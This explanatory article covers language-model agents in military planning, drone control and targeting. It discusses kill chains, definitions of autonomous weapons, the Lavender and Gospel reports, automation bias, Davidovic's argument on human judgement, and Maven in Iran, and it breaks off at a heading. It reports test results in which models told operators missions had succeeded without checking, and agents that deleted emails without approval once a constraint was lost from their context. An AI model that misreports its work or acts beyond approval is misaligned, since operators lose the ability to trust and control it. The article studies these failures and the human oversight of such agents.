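# Language-model agents and autonomous weapons: what states have tested, and who keeps control

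## What is a language-model agent, and how does it turn an order into action?

A language-model agent is a computer program that receives a goal in ordinary language, works out steps towards it and carries them out through other software. It is built around a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, and often images, that produces text, code or commands in reply to an input. Armed forces have begun to try such agents in staff planning, in the command of drones and other uncrewed vehicles, and in hacking. The subject overlaps with autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The two are distinct, however, because an agent may do work that involves no weapon, such as drafting a supply plan, and some mines and missiles selected their own targets long before language models existed.

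Military writers call the steps of an attack the kill chain. The usual American version has six steps: find (notice something of interest), fix (locate it), track (follow it as it moves), target (decide whether and how to attack it), engage (use the weapon) and assess (judge the result). An agent could in principle work at any step. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the US military promises agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (quoted in Davidovic, 2026, *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*). That is a statement of intent and doesn't show how much of this anyone has achieved.

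### From model to agent

A language model takes in text and continues it one token at a time, where a token is a short word or part of a word. On its own, the model cannot open a file or move a drone. It also retains nothing between requests, so each new input must include any earlier information the model needs.

The program around the model turns its output into action. Developers give the model a list of tools, each a function with a name, a description and some blanks to fill in, such as "fly to" with a latitude, a longitude and a height. The model answers with a request to use a tool, the program executes the request, and the result goes into the model's next input. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) built such a program at the University of California, Irvine, and described it in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*. It offers models 98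 tools for flying small drones. The tool descriptions total about 22,000 tokens, which the program sends again at every turn. The model can only request actions, and the software between it and the aircraft can block them.

An agent has two forms of memory. The working context is everything in the current input: the order, the requests so far and the results. Its length is limited, and long jobs reach the limit. Longer-term memory consists of notes or databases that the program stores and looks up later. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) adds an operator interface and an orchestrator, which breaks a task into parts and hands them to further copies of the system. In work with drones, "orchestrator" has a narrower meaning. It is software that turns a commander's order into tasks for several uncrewed vehicles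 and follows their progress. The Pentagon launched a prize contest for such software in January 2026. The paper also distinguishes between the model, the agent built on it, and the deployed system of agents and operators, because evidence about one does not automatically apply to the next.

An assigned objective is a goal that a person gives an agent without spelling out the steps. Task-directed autonomy is the agent's ability to choose and carry out steps towards that objective without getting approval for each one.

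### One order, step by step

Suppose a platoon leader with two small camera drones gives this order: "Find the fuel truck near the bridge and watch it, but do not cross the river."

The agent first has to turn the sentence into something a program can check. The goal is to keep a fuel truck in view, the search area lies around a bridge, and the constraint is a line on the map that no drone may cross. The order leaves out which bridge, how near, for how long, and what to do if the truck crosses the line, which would make the goal and the constraint conflict. Asking the platoon leader at this point takes a few seconds of their time, but if the agent guesses, it makes a tactical decision that nobody assigned to it.

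The next step is planning. According to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a language model given a description of a drone's commands can already convert "survey the perimeter at 20 m" into waypoints without special training. Here the plan might send drone A along the road north of the bridge and drone B along the bank to the south, with both staying on the near side. Whichever drone sees a tanker first would hold its position while the other moves to view it from a second angle. The orchestrator then assigns each drone its subtask and must include the river constraint, because the software on each drone works only from its own instructions.

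The agent then calls tools to set the boundary, take off, and fly to the first waypoint, observing the result after each call. In Ramos Silva and Burke's system, however, the movement tool returned "success" when the autopilot accepted a command, before the aircraft had arrived. The tool's description explained this, but in 20 trials models issued the next command without checking for arrival and then told the operator that all had gone well. This was the most common type of failure in their study.

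Suppose drone A reports a long vehicle with a cylindrical tank. The agent compares this report with other information. Davidovic describes a hypothetical case in which radar puts a vehicle at 45 miles per hour and a camera puts it at 38. A language model might recognise that both readings come from one vehicle, seen with different delays, where older software would need a rule written for that pair of sensors. If the match looks doubtful, the agent replans and sends drone B round to the other side. The loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal, a constraint blocks it, a battery runs low or a person cancels. An order to "watch" has no natural end, so someone has to set the point at which the agent stops.

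### Why the language model leaves the flying to other software

Most designs split this work into layers. A large model plans, taking seconds over each decision. A smaller model on the vehicle, which can work without a radio link, handles local tasks such as following the truck on camera. Conventional flight software turns "hold here" into motor speeds and corrects for wind. The survey *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (2026) treats the handover between planner and controller as the central design choice. The planner may pass down a target position, a region of the image or the name of a skill, and the controller finds the path. The American company Scout AI showed a military version of this split. TechSpot reported that a model with over 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) delegated tasks to models of around 10 billion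 on the vehicles.

The work is split this way because language models are slow. In Ramos Silva and Burke's system, the model issues commands on a scale of seconds, while the autopilot stabilises the aircraft hundreds of times a second. In *HiMe* (2026), a robot system's planning calls took a median of 39 seconds through a remote service and six to seven seconds on local machines. Onboard hardware is improving, and *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026) measured 0.03 to 0.11 seconds per token, depending on model size, on a computer weighing about 80 grams. At 0.06 seconds per token, a 50-token reply still takes three seconds, during which a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 45 metres.

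*Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for how long a drone can wait for a model's answer. While it waits, the drone drifts a distance roughly equal to its speed times the delay, so the longest tolerable delay is the largest error it can recover from divided by its speed. In the paper's simulated corridor that was 2.5 metres divided by 0.5 metres per second, or five seconds. A model with 11 billion parameters answered in 3.3 seconds on a desktop computer and completed every mission. On a laptop the same model took 31 seconds and completed 31% of them. A much smaller model completed 80% on the laptop, but only about a sixth of its answers came in the required format and the control software discarded the rest, so the conventional software, which ran at 30 to 50 cycles a second, must have done most of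 that flying.

There are partial exceptions. *LiteVLA-H* (Williams, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) runs a single very small model, with 256 million parameters, at two rates, a fast one for short guidance commands and a slower one for describing the scene. Restricting the model to a tiny command language also brings the delay under half a second, according to the July 2026 review. That is fast enough to change a plan in flight but still far too slow to keep an aircraft level.

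Timing is another job for ordinary code. Ramos Silva and Burke asked eleven model configurations to hover for "about ten seconds" in 110 simulated flights. Only 26 flights came within two seconds of that, and the hovers lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds. A model without a clock can wait only by making another tool call, so the length of the hover depended on how many calls it made and how long each took.

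### When "watch" becomes "strike"

Changing one word of the order and fitting one of the drones with an explosive charge could turn this system into a weapon. The model, the loop and most of the tools can stay the same.

| Step | "Watch it" | "Strike it" |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Search the near bank for a tanker | The same search, but a false match can start an attack |
| Fix | Locate it well enough to point a camera | Locate it well enough to hit it |
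| Track | Keep it in view | Keep it in view and stay certain that it is the same truck |
| Target | Choose a viewing angle | Decide whether the truck is a lawful target, who is near it, and when to attack |
| Engage | Nothing happens | The drone hits the truck |
| Assess | Report what the camera shows | Judge the damage and perhaps attack again |

The agent uses physical force only at the "engage" step, but the earlier steps determine who is hit. Those same steps seemed harmless when the order was to watch, because a mistaken identification would only have wasted ten minutes of battery, but now it kills a driver.

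The constraint changes too. "Do not cross the river" plainly covers the drones' search, but leaves unclear whether the agent may hit a truck that is halfway over the bridge. Since an agent repeats its loop until it reaches the goal, it will attack again if it assesses the target as "still moving", unless somebody has capped the number of attacks. Where a person must approve, and what counts as approval, are legal and political questions as well as technical ones.

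### Where the order can go wrong

The simplest failure is a misheard order. Speech software may drop the "not" from "do not cross". The software may also get the words right but the numbers may be converted wrongly. Drones measure height from sea level, from the launch point or downwards from a reference, and Ramos Silva and Burke found five cases in their own code where mixing these had turned "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground. Reading the order back to the commander in plain words catches misheard words but probably misses errors in converting the numbers.

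An agent can also lose a constraint when a long job fills its working context, because the program usually replaces the history with a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but to do nothing until told. It deleted nothing before the summary in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. Across their wider tests, the summaries kept an average of 17% of such side constraints, while keeping the constraints in a separate list and adding it back after each summary preserved over 90%. *Governance Decay* (2026) points to the same mechanism. Agents never broke the rule when the summary kept it, but broke it in 38% of cases when the summary left it out.

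Prohibitions may weaken more than other instructions as a conversation gets longer. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that one model's obedience to a "never" rule fell from 73% at the fifth turn of a conversation to 33% at the sixteenth, while its obedience to an "always" rule stayed at 100%. An order not to cross a river is also a "never" rule and might weaken in the same way. That is a guess, because the rules tested concerned formatting, such as bullet points, and one of the four models he examined closely showed no such decay.

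The better remedy is to store the river boundary outside the model, so that enforcing it does not depend on the model's memory. Ramos Silva and Burke's server does this by checking every movement against a stored boundary, called a geofence. In 110 simulated trials, they ordered models to fly an aircraft 50 kilometres away, far outside the geofence. The model declined in 48 trials, the server blocked the command in the other 62, and no aircraft left the permitted zone. This works because a river can be drawn as a line on a map, which is not possible for a rule such as "do not strike if civilians are close".

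Identifying the wrong object is a harder problem. A water tanker looks much like a fuel tanker, and a system that can combine two sensor readings of one vehicle can also mistake two vehicles for one. Passing information between layers can make this worse. If the onboard model sends the planner only the sentence "fuel truck at the bridge", the planner doesn't get the image or any indication of how uncertain the identification was.

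Stale memory causes a similar error later. A truck last seen ten minutes ago and moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be almost seven kilometres away, but the agent's memory still places it at the bridge. Richard and colleagues point out that such memory can persist across sessions and changes of operator, so a new watch can start with outdated information. In the Irvine system, when the aircraft's own data are missing or out of date, the server refuses take-offs and new movements but still permits landing and return.

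An enemy will try to jam the drone's radio link. An autopilot that loses the link can circle, hover or fly home. In one simulated flight of 37.8 minutes, set up by a fixed script rather than a language model, the controlling program disappeared for four minutes and the drone kept flying because its route was stored on the autopilot. When language models supervised a long survey mission, three of nine trials passed. An onboard model could keep watching the truck without a link, which is much of its military appeal. It could also carry out an order to strike, and the platoon leader would have no way to call it off.

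### How small errors add up

If a job takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the whole job, the chance of success is *pⁿ*. At 98% a step, a ten-step job succeeds about 82% of the time and a twenty-step job about 67%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) draws attention to how the length of job an agent can manage depends on *p*. Solving *pᴴ = s* gives the length *H* at which the chance of success falls to *s*, which is *H = ln s / ln p*. Success drops below one half at 35 steps when each step is 98% reliable, and at 69 steps when each is 99% reliable. A gain of one percentage point therefore nearly doubles the length of job an agent can manage.

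The formula assumes that steps are independent, that *p* stays constant and that no mistake gets corrected. A tester can measure each step in isolation and multiply the results only if the steps are independent, and real steps are linked. If an agent's only weakness were misreading the map on one mission in fifty, and every other step depended on the map, a twenty-step mission would succeed 98% of the time, not the 67% given by the formula.

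Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested the formula on chains of up to twenty linked office-software tasks. One model passed 94.9% of single tasks, so the formula predicts that it would pass about 35% of twenty-task chains. It passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not recheck every intermediate step. Part seems to be real, because a model that completes the early tasks in a chain tends to complete the rest. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) therefore calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". The survey's alternative is that runs either go well or fail completely, which is no more reassuring for a commander because there is no reliable way to tell in advance which will happen.

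Checks and retries also raise the chance of success. If a check catches a share *c* of the errors and the agent retries each caught step once, the chance of getting a step right rises from *p* to *p + (1 − p)·c·p*. With *p* at 98%, twenty steps succeed about 95% of the time if the check catches nine errors in ten, and 81% of the time if it catches half. This assumes that the check never rejects good work and that the agent can repeat the step, which is possible after a blurred photograph but not after an explosion.

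The formula also assumes that something acts on the warning. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model examine 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents worked together. The first error typically came less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent used it. A second look by the same system, at the same picture and with the same belief already in its context, therefore helps much less than the formula suggests. A separate checker that reads the unused evidence should do better.

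### Four kinds of evidence

Much of what armed forces do with agents is secret, and what becomes public varies greatly in strength. It falls into four kinds.

Plans and contracts show what a government wants and will pay for. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched "Agent Network", which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. Richard and colleagues note that the Pentagon promised rigorous testing in its announcement. The announcement is evidence that the programme exists, but it doesn't establish whether the system works.

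A demonstration shows that something worked at least once, under conditions the demonstrator chose. The number of attempts also matters, but companies seldom publish it. Ramos Silva and Burke reported theirs for a test on real drones, in which models from five providers each completed an unfamiliar task on two different aircraft. This took twenty attempts in total. Ramos Silva and Burke treat the flights as proof of feasibility and don't calculate a success rate from them.

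Reports of use are statements by officials, soldiers, companies or journalists that a system has been used in real operations. They can be important but vague about what the software did. Davidovic cites reporting on language models in the 2026 war on Iran, but she also writes that no public evidence shows that a language-model agent is central to Lattice, the battle-management platform of the American company Anduril. A model that summarises reports for an analyst counts as a language model in use, but it is not an agent directing an attack.

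Measured tests with published results state the task, the number of trials and the failures. They are the strongest of the four, but nearly all the tests in this section involved simulators, email or office software, with no enemy trying to deceive the system. A result also holds only for what the scorer checked. For example, all 110 of Ramos Silva and Burke's hovering flights counted as passes because the scoring covered only the height reached and whether the drone had landed, not how long it hovered.

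## Where does decision support end and autonomous action begin?

The official definitions separate decision support from autonomous weapons at one point in the kill chain, the choice of the particular target. A decision-support system informs or advises a person who makes that choice, while an autonomous weapon system makes the choice itself and attacks. The type of software can't settle which category an agent belongs to, since an agent told to "watch" a fuel truck and one told to "strike" it may run on the same software. The distinction works well enough for a missile, but less well for an agent that spends an hour working out which trucks to show the person.

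### The definitions in force

The US Department of Defense's policy directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". It defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one intended to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive also counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, though they are designed to let a person stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

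"Selecting" here means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. As long as the operator makes that selection, a machine can do nearly all the work in the kill chain without the weapon counting as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon may search for possible targets, track and identify them, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer itself to the target.

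This wording has barely changed since 2012 (Human Rights Watch, 2023). A presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The deadline passed in September and no revised version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the one to quote.

The other definition comes from talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates preparing for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report includes a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, described a "functionally integrated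 combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a person intervening. In the adopted version, the key words are "is capable of". The chair said shortly before the adoption that these words apply to everything after them, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had considered making the designer's purpose or the weapon's primary function decisive, but did not.

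Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows the talks, recorded in its *CCW Report* that the chair restored the word "identify" to the draft and added a new subparagraph because some feared the word would narrow the definition. The fear makes sense for agents. If one system identifies the truck and another selects and hits it, neither does all three things, and the two count as one weapon only under the idea of an integrated combination. In August the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body concerned with the laws of war, called the wording at the time workable and urged states not to reduce its scope. The characterisation remains a working one. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reported that in November states agreed only to continue the talks for two years.

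Washington's text and Geneva's can classify the same weapon differently. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said that an operator makes the final call on each attack. Used that way, the Altius would be semi-autonomous for the Pentagon, whose definition turns on what a weapon "is intended" to do. In Geneva its capability would probably bring it within the characterisation, whatever its users intend. (These are a company's descriptions of its own product, and no published test backs them.)

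The two texts nearly agree on groups of targets. A particular formation of tanks that a person has picked out counts as a specific group, but "tanks" in general does not. Just Security tests this distinction with a hypothetical drone swarm launched at a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not specify whether the operator has still selected the targets if the swarm then searches the area for individual tanks.

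The question of where autonomous action begins predates language models. From the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radars, which arguably made it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Its operators chose the type of target, and the drone found the specific radar to attack.

The directive's focus on weapons makes it hard to apply to some agents. It doesn't cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapon systems, exclusions that the Congressional Research Service (2026) also lists. An agent that builds a target list on a server in another country may therefore fall outside it. The American company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation, and Just Security finds it unclear where this would fit in the Pentagon's categories.

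### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses different terms. A person is "in the loop" if the system cannot attack until they approve, "on the loop" if it attacks unless they stop it, and "out of the loop" if it attacks with no one able to approve or stop it. "In the loop" roughly matches the semi-autonomous category, and "on the loop" is closest to the operator-supervised one.

These are not official Pentagon terms. CSIS, a Washington think tank, noted in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 directive, that "human in the loop" never appeared in department policy. The 2023 directive does not use it either, but officials still do. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", without defining which decisions are critical. The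 same story, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, reported that a targeting doctrine approved in April describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop. The doctrine sets out plans and does not show that such systems are in use.

The loop terms also describe only a person's place in the decision process, not how much that person reviews. An officer who approves a strike is "in the loop" whether they have read the whole file or seen only a name and a photograph.

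### Three questions

To tell decision support from autonomous action, it helps to ask who sets the objective, who picks the particular target, and whether a person can stop the attack in time.

Whether an operator can stop a mistaken attack depends partly on how much time they have and how many drones they supervise. If a drone starts its dive 600 metres away at 40 metres per second, it hits in 15 seconds. An operator who watches only that drone, over a working radio link, has some chance of noticing a mistake and cancelling. An operator who supervises twelve drones and looks at each for five seconds sees each one only once a minute. Both operators are "on the loop" and have a cancel button, but the second will usually be looking at another drone.

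Here are the answers for five kinds of system:

| System | Who sets the objective? | Who picks the particular target? | Can a person stop the attack in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report summariser | The analyst who asks for the summary | People, though they may never read what the summary left out | Yes. The software cannot start an attack |
| Target-list generator | The staff who set the criteria | The machine nominates and a person approves | Yes, if the reviewer has the time and evidence to say no |
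| Voice-to-command translator | The person speaking | The speaker, unless the software mishears or fills a gap | Before the command goes out, if the software reads it back. After that it depends on the weapon |
| Agent that redirects sensors | A commander, with sub-goals added by the agent | People, from among the things the agent chose to look at | Yes. The agent controls no weapon |
| Onboard model that orders an attack | A commander, before or during the flight | The model | Only with a working link and enough seconds |

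Only the last is plainly an autonomous weapon. The summariser is plainly decision support, although a bad omission can still get someone killed. The translator can pick a target, even though it looks like a mere convenience. If a commander says "hit the tank by the bridge" and there are two tanks, the software picks the target when it sends a command for one of them without asking. The sensor agent never nominates targets, but nobody will see a vehicle, or the school bus behind it, on a screen if no camera was pointed at them.

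The second question can be divided further. The laws of war require attackers to verify their targets, and Sari (2026) divides this duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and singling out the actual person or object. Sari argues that because the duty concerns that actual person or object, nobody can fully meet it when they switch on an autonomous weapon. Some of the work remains until the weapon has found its target. With the onboard model in the table, that work happens during the flight, when the machine may be out of contact.

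### Lavender and Gospel

Two Israeli systems reportedly used in Gaza show how far a machine can shape a decision that a person formally makes. The magazines +972 and Local Call described Gospel in November 2023 and Lavender in April 2024, relying heavily on unnamed intelligence officers. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender, by the magazines' account, scored almost everyone in Gaza for likely membership of an armed group, and early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, and sources said the main check was whether the target was a man. They also said the army had checked a sample by hand and found Lavender right about nine times in ten.

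The Israeli army disputes this account. It has called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied using an AI system to identify militants, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Reports of use conflict, and no outsider has measured how the systems performed or how long reviewers took.

If the officers are right, the number of names matters as much as the error rate. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. An error rate of one in ten would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked.

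By the formal test, both systems are decision support, because people set the objective and a person approved each attack and could have refused. But the software had already selected which names people reviewed, and perhaps in what order. A reviewer who sees a name already marked as a militant's is checking a conclusion rather than building a case from the evidence. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (2026) raises the same doubt about targeting software in Gaza and Ukraine, where a human in the loop may not be enough to produce a meaningful judgement.

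Published accounts describe Lavender and Gospel as software that scores and recommends. They give no sign that either is a language-model agent, which would plan steps and call tools. The reported use of the language model Claude in the American campaign against Iran is a separate case.

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Twenty seconds would matter less if people could reliably spot bad advice in that time. Psychologists call too much trust in machine advice "automation bias". A person may miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or follow the machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

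In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a simulated flight task, with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid monitored better than people with it. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to announce, and some followed its wrong recommendations even though their training and fully accurate instruments contradicted them.

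*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reported a preregistered experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, with advice said to come from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-trust it, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Trust also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the adviser was presented as highly competent. A short introductory course might therefore move military staff from slight distrust of AI to over-trust.

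That last step is an inference. The participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with nobody's life at stake, and trained officers may behave differently. The experiment also didn't involve a language model that produces fluent arguments for its answer. Those arguments might make people trust the answer too readily, or they might give a careful reader something to check.

Still, results like these weaken the idea that a person's presence is a safeguard in itself. In a statement to a United Nations meeting on military AI, Bode (2026) used decision support as the clearest example, because operators have the final say over targets but may still not exercise judgement. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the campaign group Human Rights Watch adds opacity and speed to the list of causes, and argues that a force that deliberately cuts the time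 for checking targets cannot use lack of time as an excuse.

### Davidovic's argument

Automation bias is a weakness in the person who approves the action, and training or better screens might reduce it. But Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that with some language-model agents, even an alert and well-trained approver would contribute little substantive judgement, because the important choices come earlier in the process.

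Her claim concerns agents used in lethal operations for data fusion (combining reports from many sensors and sources into one picture), intelligence analysis or battle management. She accepts that other military agents may be compatible with human control, and that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with the uses she describes. Her argument is philosophical and relies on hypothetical cases rather than experiments.

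She identifies four features that make agents useful in this work and argues that each also moves authority away from people. The first is initiative. An agent that is unsure whether an object is a target can send another drone or try another kind of analysis without going back to the operator. It also decides when to ask for help, whereas older software called for a person at thresholds its programmers had fixed. An agent that remembers how tree shade once altered a vehicle's colour might go ahead at a lower confidence level.

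The second is interpretation. A commander can say during an operation that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage, and the agent can work out which one from a trace of blue on three cameras that matches the hostage's clothes. Nobody has to program that search in advance. But the agent also interprets its own rules, including the rule about when to consult a human, in a way that neither an operator nor a later investigator can easily follow.

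The third feature is goal-directedness. An agent told to maintain air superiority over a sector might create sub-goals for surveillance, spotting threats and coordinating interceptors, then reorder them when a new radar track appears. It reworks the commander's intention as it does this. The fourth, dynamic memory, lets an agent raise its threat assessment of a quiet area because a similar radar pattern once came before an ambush. The agent may then treat two situations differently when they look the same to the operator, who cannot tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake.

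Davidovic describes what moves as two kinds of authority. Normative authority is the right and power to make choices that matter morally and legally. Epistemic authority, in her usage, is the right and the duty to form the beliefs on which those choices rest. The rest of her argument runs as follows:

1. Nearly every proposal for governing military AI requires some human judgement in the kill chain. Its advocates want it for different reasons: safety, responsibility, human dignity or the stability of institutions.
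2. Whatever the reason, there is a minimum. A person's judgement has to be a key part of the explanation, in ordinary language, of why one target was hit and another was not.
3. Data fusion and intelligence analysis often supply most of that explanation.
4. If an agent does this work, the initiative and interpretation in it belong to the agent.
5. Human judgement in that part of the kill chain therefore falls below the minimum, even with a person present.

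The second step matters most. It doesn't require a person to make every choice, but showing that the attack needed someone's approval is not enough to satisfy it.

### Her replies to three objections

Davidovic accepts that people need not exercise judgement at every step, but thinks that judgement exercised earlier, when they design and test the agent, can be too remote. An agent that rewrites its sub-goals and learns from its own history can produce an attack that neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's would explain. She does not say exactly when judgement becomes too remote, but calls this one of the most important questions in the debate.

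Another objection is that people could supervise the agent while it works. She takes this seriously, since real oversight would satisfy at least some of those who insist on human judgement. But she thinks that in practice an agent sifts too much material, too quickly and too unpredictably, for a person to follow. The supervisor would need another AI system to interpret the first, and would then be judging whether that system was working properly instead of whether a vehicle was a lawful target.

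The most important objection for Lavender-like cases is that a human still makes the final decision. Davidovic responds with an analogy. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man. The officer's omission is the main explanation for the error, even though the prosecutor signed the papers. Davidovic thinks a commander who reasons from evidence selected by an agent is in the prosecutor's position.

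She considers two policies. The first is to ban language-model agents from data fusion and intelligence analysis in the kill chain. She rejects this as unrealistic because armed forces are already buying and building such agents, though she leaves open whether they should be banned in an ideal world. The second is to stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard where it can't serve as one. Governments would instead develop new tests for these agents and the teams that use them, require oversight mechanisms (including parts of the software that no language model interprets), and limit how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome. She calls insisting on a final signature "window-dressing" that draws attention away from measures that might work.

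### The case on the other side

Commanders have never worked from raw data. Intelligence officers decide which reports to pass up, interpreters choose between possible translations, and a tired captain condenses forty pages into one. The police officer in the analogy is human too. If a decision lacks judgement whenever someone else has filtered the evidence, most command decisions lacked it before computers were involved.

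Davidovic could reply that when a staff officer does the filtering, the explanation of the strike still contains a person's judgement, and somebody can question that person or put them on trial. This reply works if the purpose of human involvement is responsibility, and perhaps if it is dignity. It works much less well if the purpose is safety, because an overloaded staff may discard the alibi more often than an agent would. In an earlier article summarised by PRIO, the Oslo institute, she similarly warned that calls for "meaningful human control" stay vague until people specify the purposes and types of human involvement they want.

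The other reply is that designers can restrict an agent. She argues that even a hard-coded rule about consulting a human is open to the language model's interpretation, but this does not hold for rules that separate software enforces, such as the geofence in Ramos Silva and Burke's drone trials. Ordinary code could also stop an agent from changing its own confidence threshold or using memories of earlier missions, or require a person's approval before any object enters a target list. It could log everything the agent discarded and show an analyst a random sample.

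Such restrictions can't guarantee that the agent has recognised the one photograph that matters, and a log of ten thousand discarded images is no use to someone who has 20 seconds to review it. The restrictions also reduce speed and flexibility, which are the reasons for buying an agent. An agent that consults a person at fixed points and shows the evidence it rejected may well leave room for real judgement, but it would be slower than the agents Davidovic has in mind, and an armed force under attack will be tempted to loosen the restrictions.

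Researchers could test part of this disagreement by experiment. They could plant errors in a body of raw intelligence, have a human staff and an agent each prepare target files from it, give each set of files to a different group of officers, and count how many errors remain at final approval. This would test the claim about safety, but it would not settle who should answer for the errors that got through.

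## How have armed forces used language models for planning and targeting?

Most publicly known uses are American. Military staff use language models to search intelligence and compare plans and, according to unnamed sources, to suggest and rank targets. In the published accounts, a person still approves each attack, so these uses count as decision support. Information about real operations comes from reports of use, mostly of the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The US Air Force and Army have also tested software that writes battle plans and published some of the results.

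### What Maven does and what the language model adds

Maven brings military data into one program where staff can find targets and plan strikes. At a Palantir conference in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described its use in Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he said Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a given target and generated courses of action, which are possible plans for a commander to consider, covering the direction of attack and the munitions to use. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

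Much planning and targeting work needs no language model. Maven, for example, also contains image-recognition software. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that this software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather, the software's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures measure image recognition, not language models, though critics often quote them in arguments about language models in targeting.

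The language model lets staff question the data in plain English. An analyst might ask which radars near a port have moved since yesterday and receive one paragraph drawn from several sources, instead of opening each source and comparing the dates. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) explains that Palantir builds this function into Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which accepts models from other companies. Military and industry sources told CBS News, in *AI warfare is here* (2026), that the model behind Maven's interface was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic.

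Some reports describe uses beyond search and synthesis. *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (Brennan Center, 2026) says the Pentagon has reportedly used AI in Iran to recommend hundreds of targets, locate them, rank them and assess whether striking them would be legal. The Decoder attributes roughly 1,000 suggested targets on the first day of the war to Claude working inside Maven. These accounts do not make clear whether Claude picked the targets from raw intelligence, which would give it far more influence, or put into words a list that other parts of Maven had compiled. They also do not establish whether it worked as an agent or simply answered questions.

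### Three minutes in Morocco

Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News that during African Lion 2026, an American-led exercise with 30 partner nations, staff in an operations centre in Agadir used Palantir's Maven platform to reach a decision in three minutes. He said it might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person then approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to strike it.

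That would make the process 40 to 60 times faster. But the figure compares one demonstration drill with an officer's estimate of how long similar work used to take. Nobody published a timed trial of the old method or checked whether the faster decisions were as good. The language model also can't account for the whole gain, since five years of better data links and Maven's other software would have saved time without it.

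Leonguerrero said that systems able to decide when to fire without a person in the loop already exist, though he was not describing Maven. He would not say whether any real operation had used one.

### Venezuela and Iran

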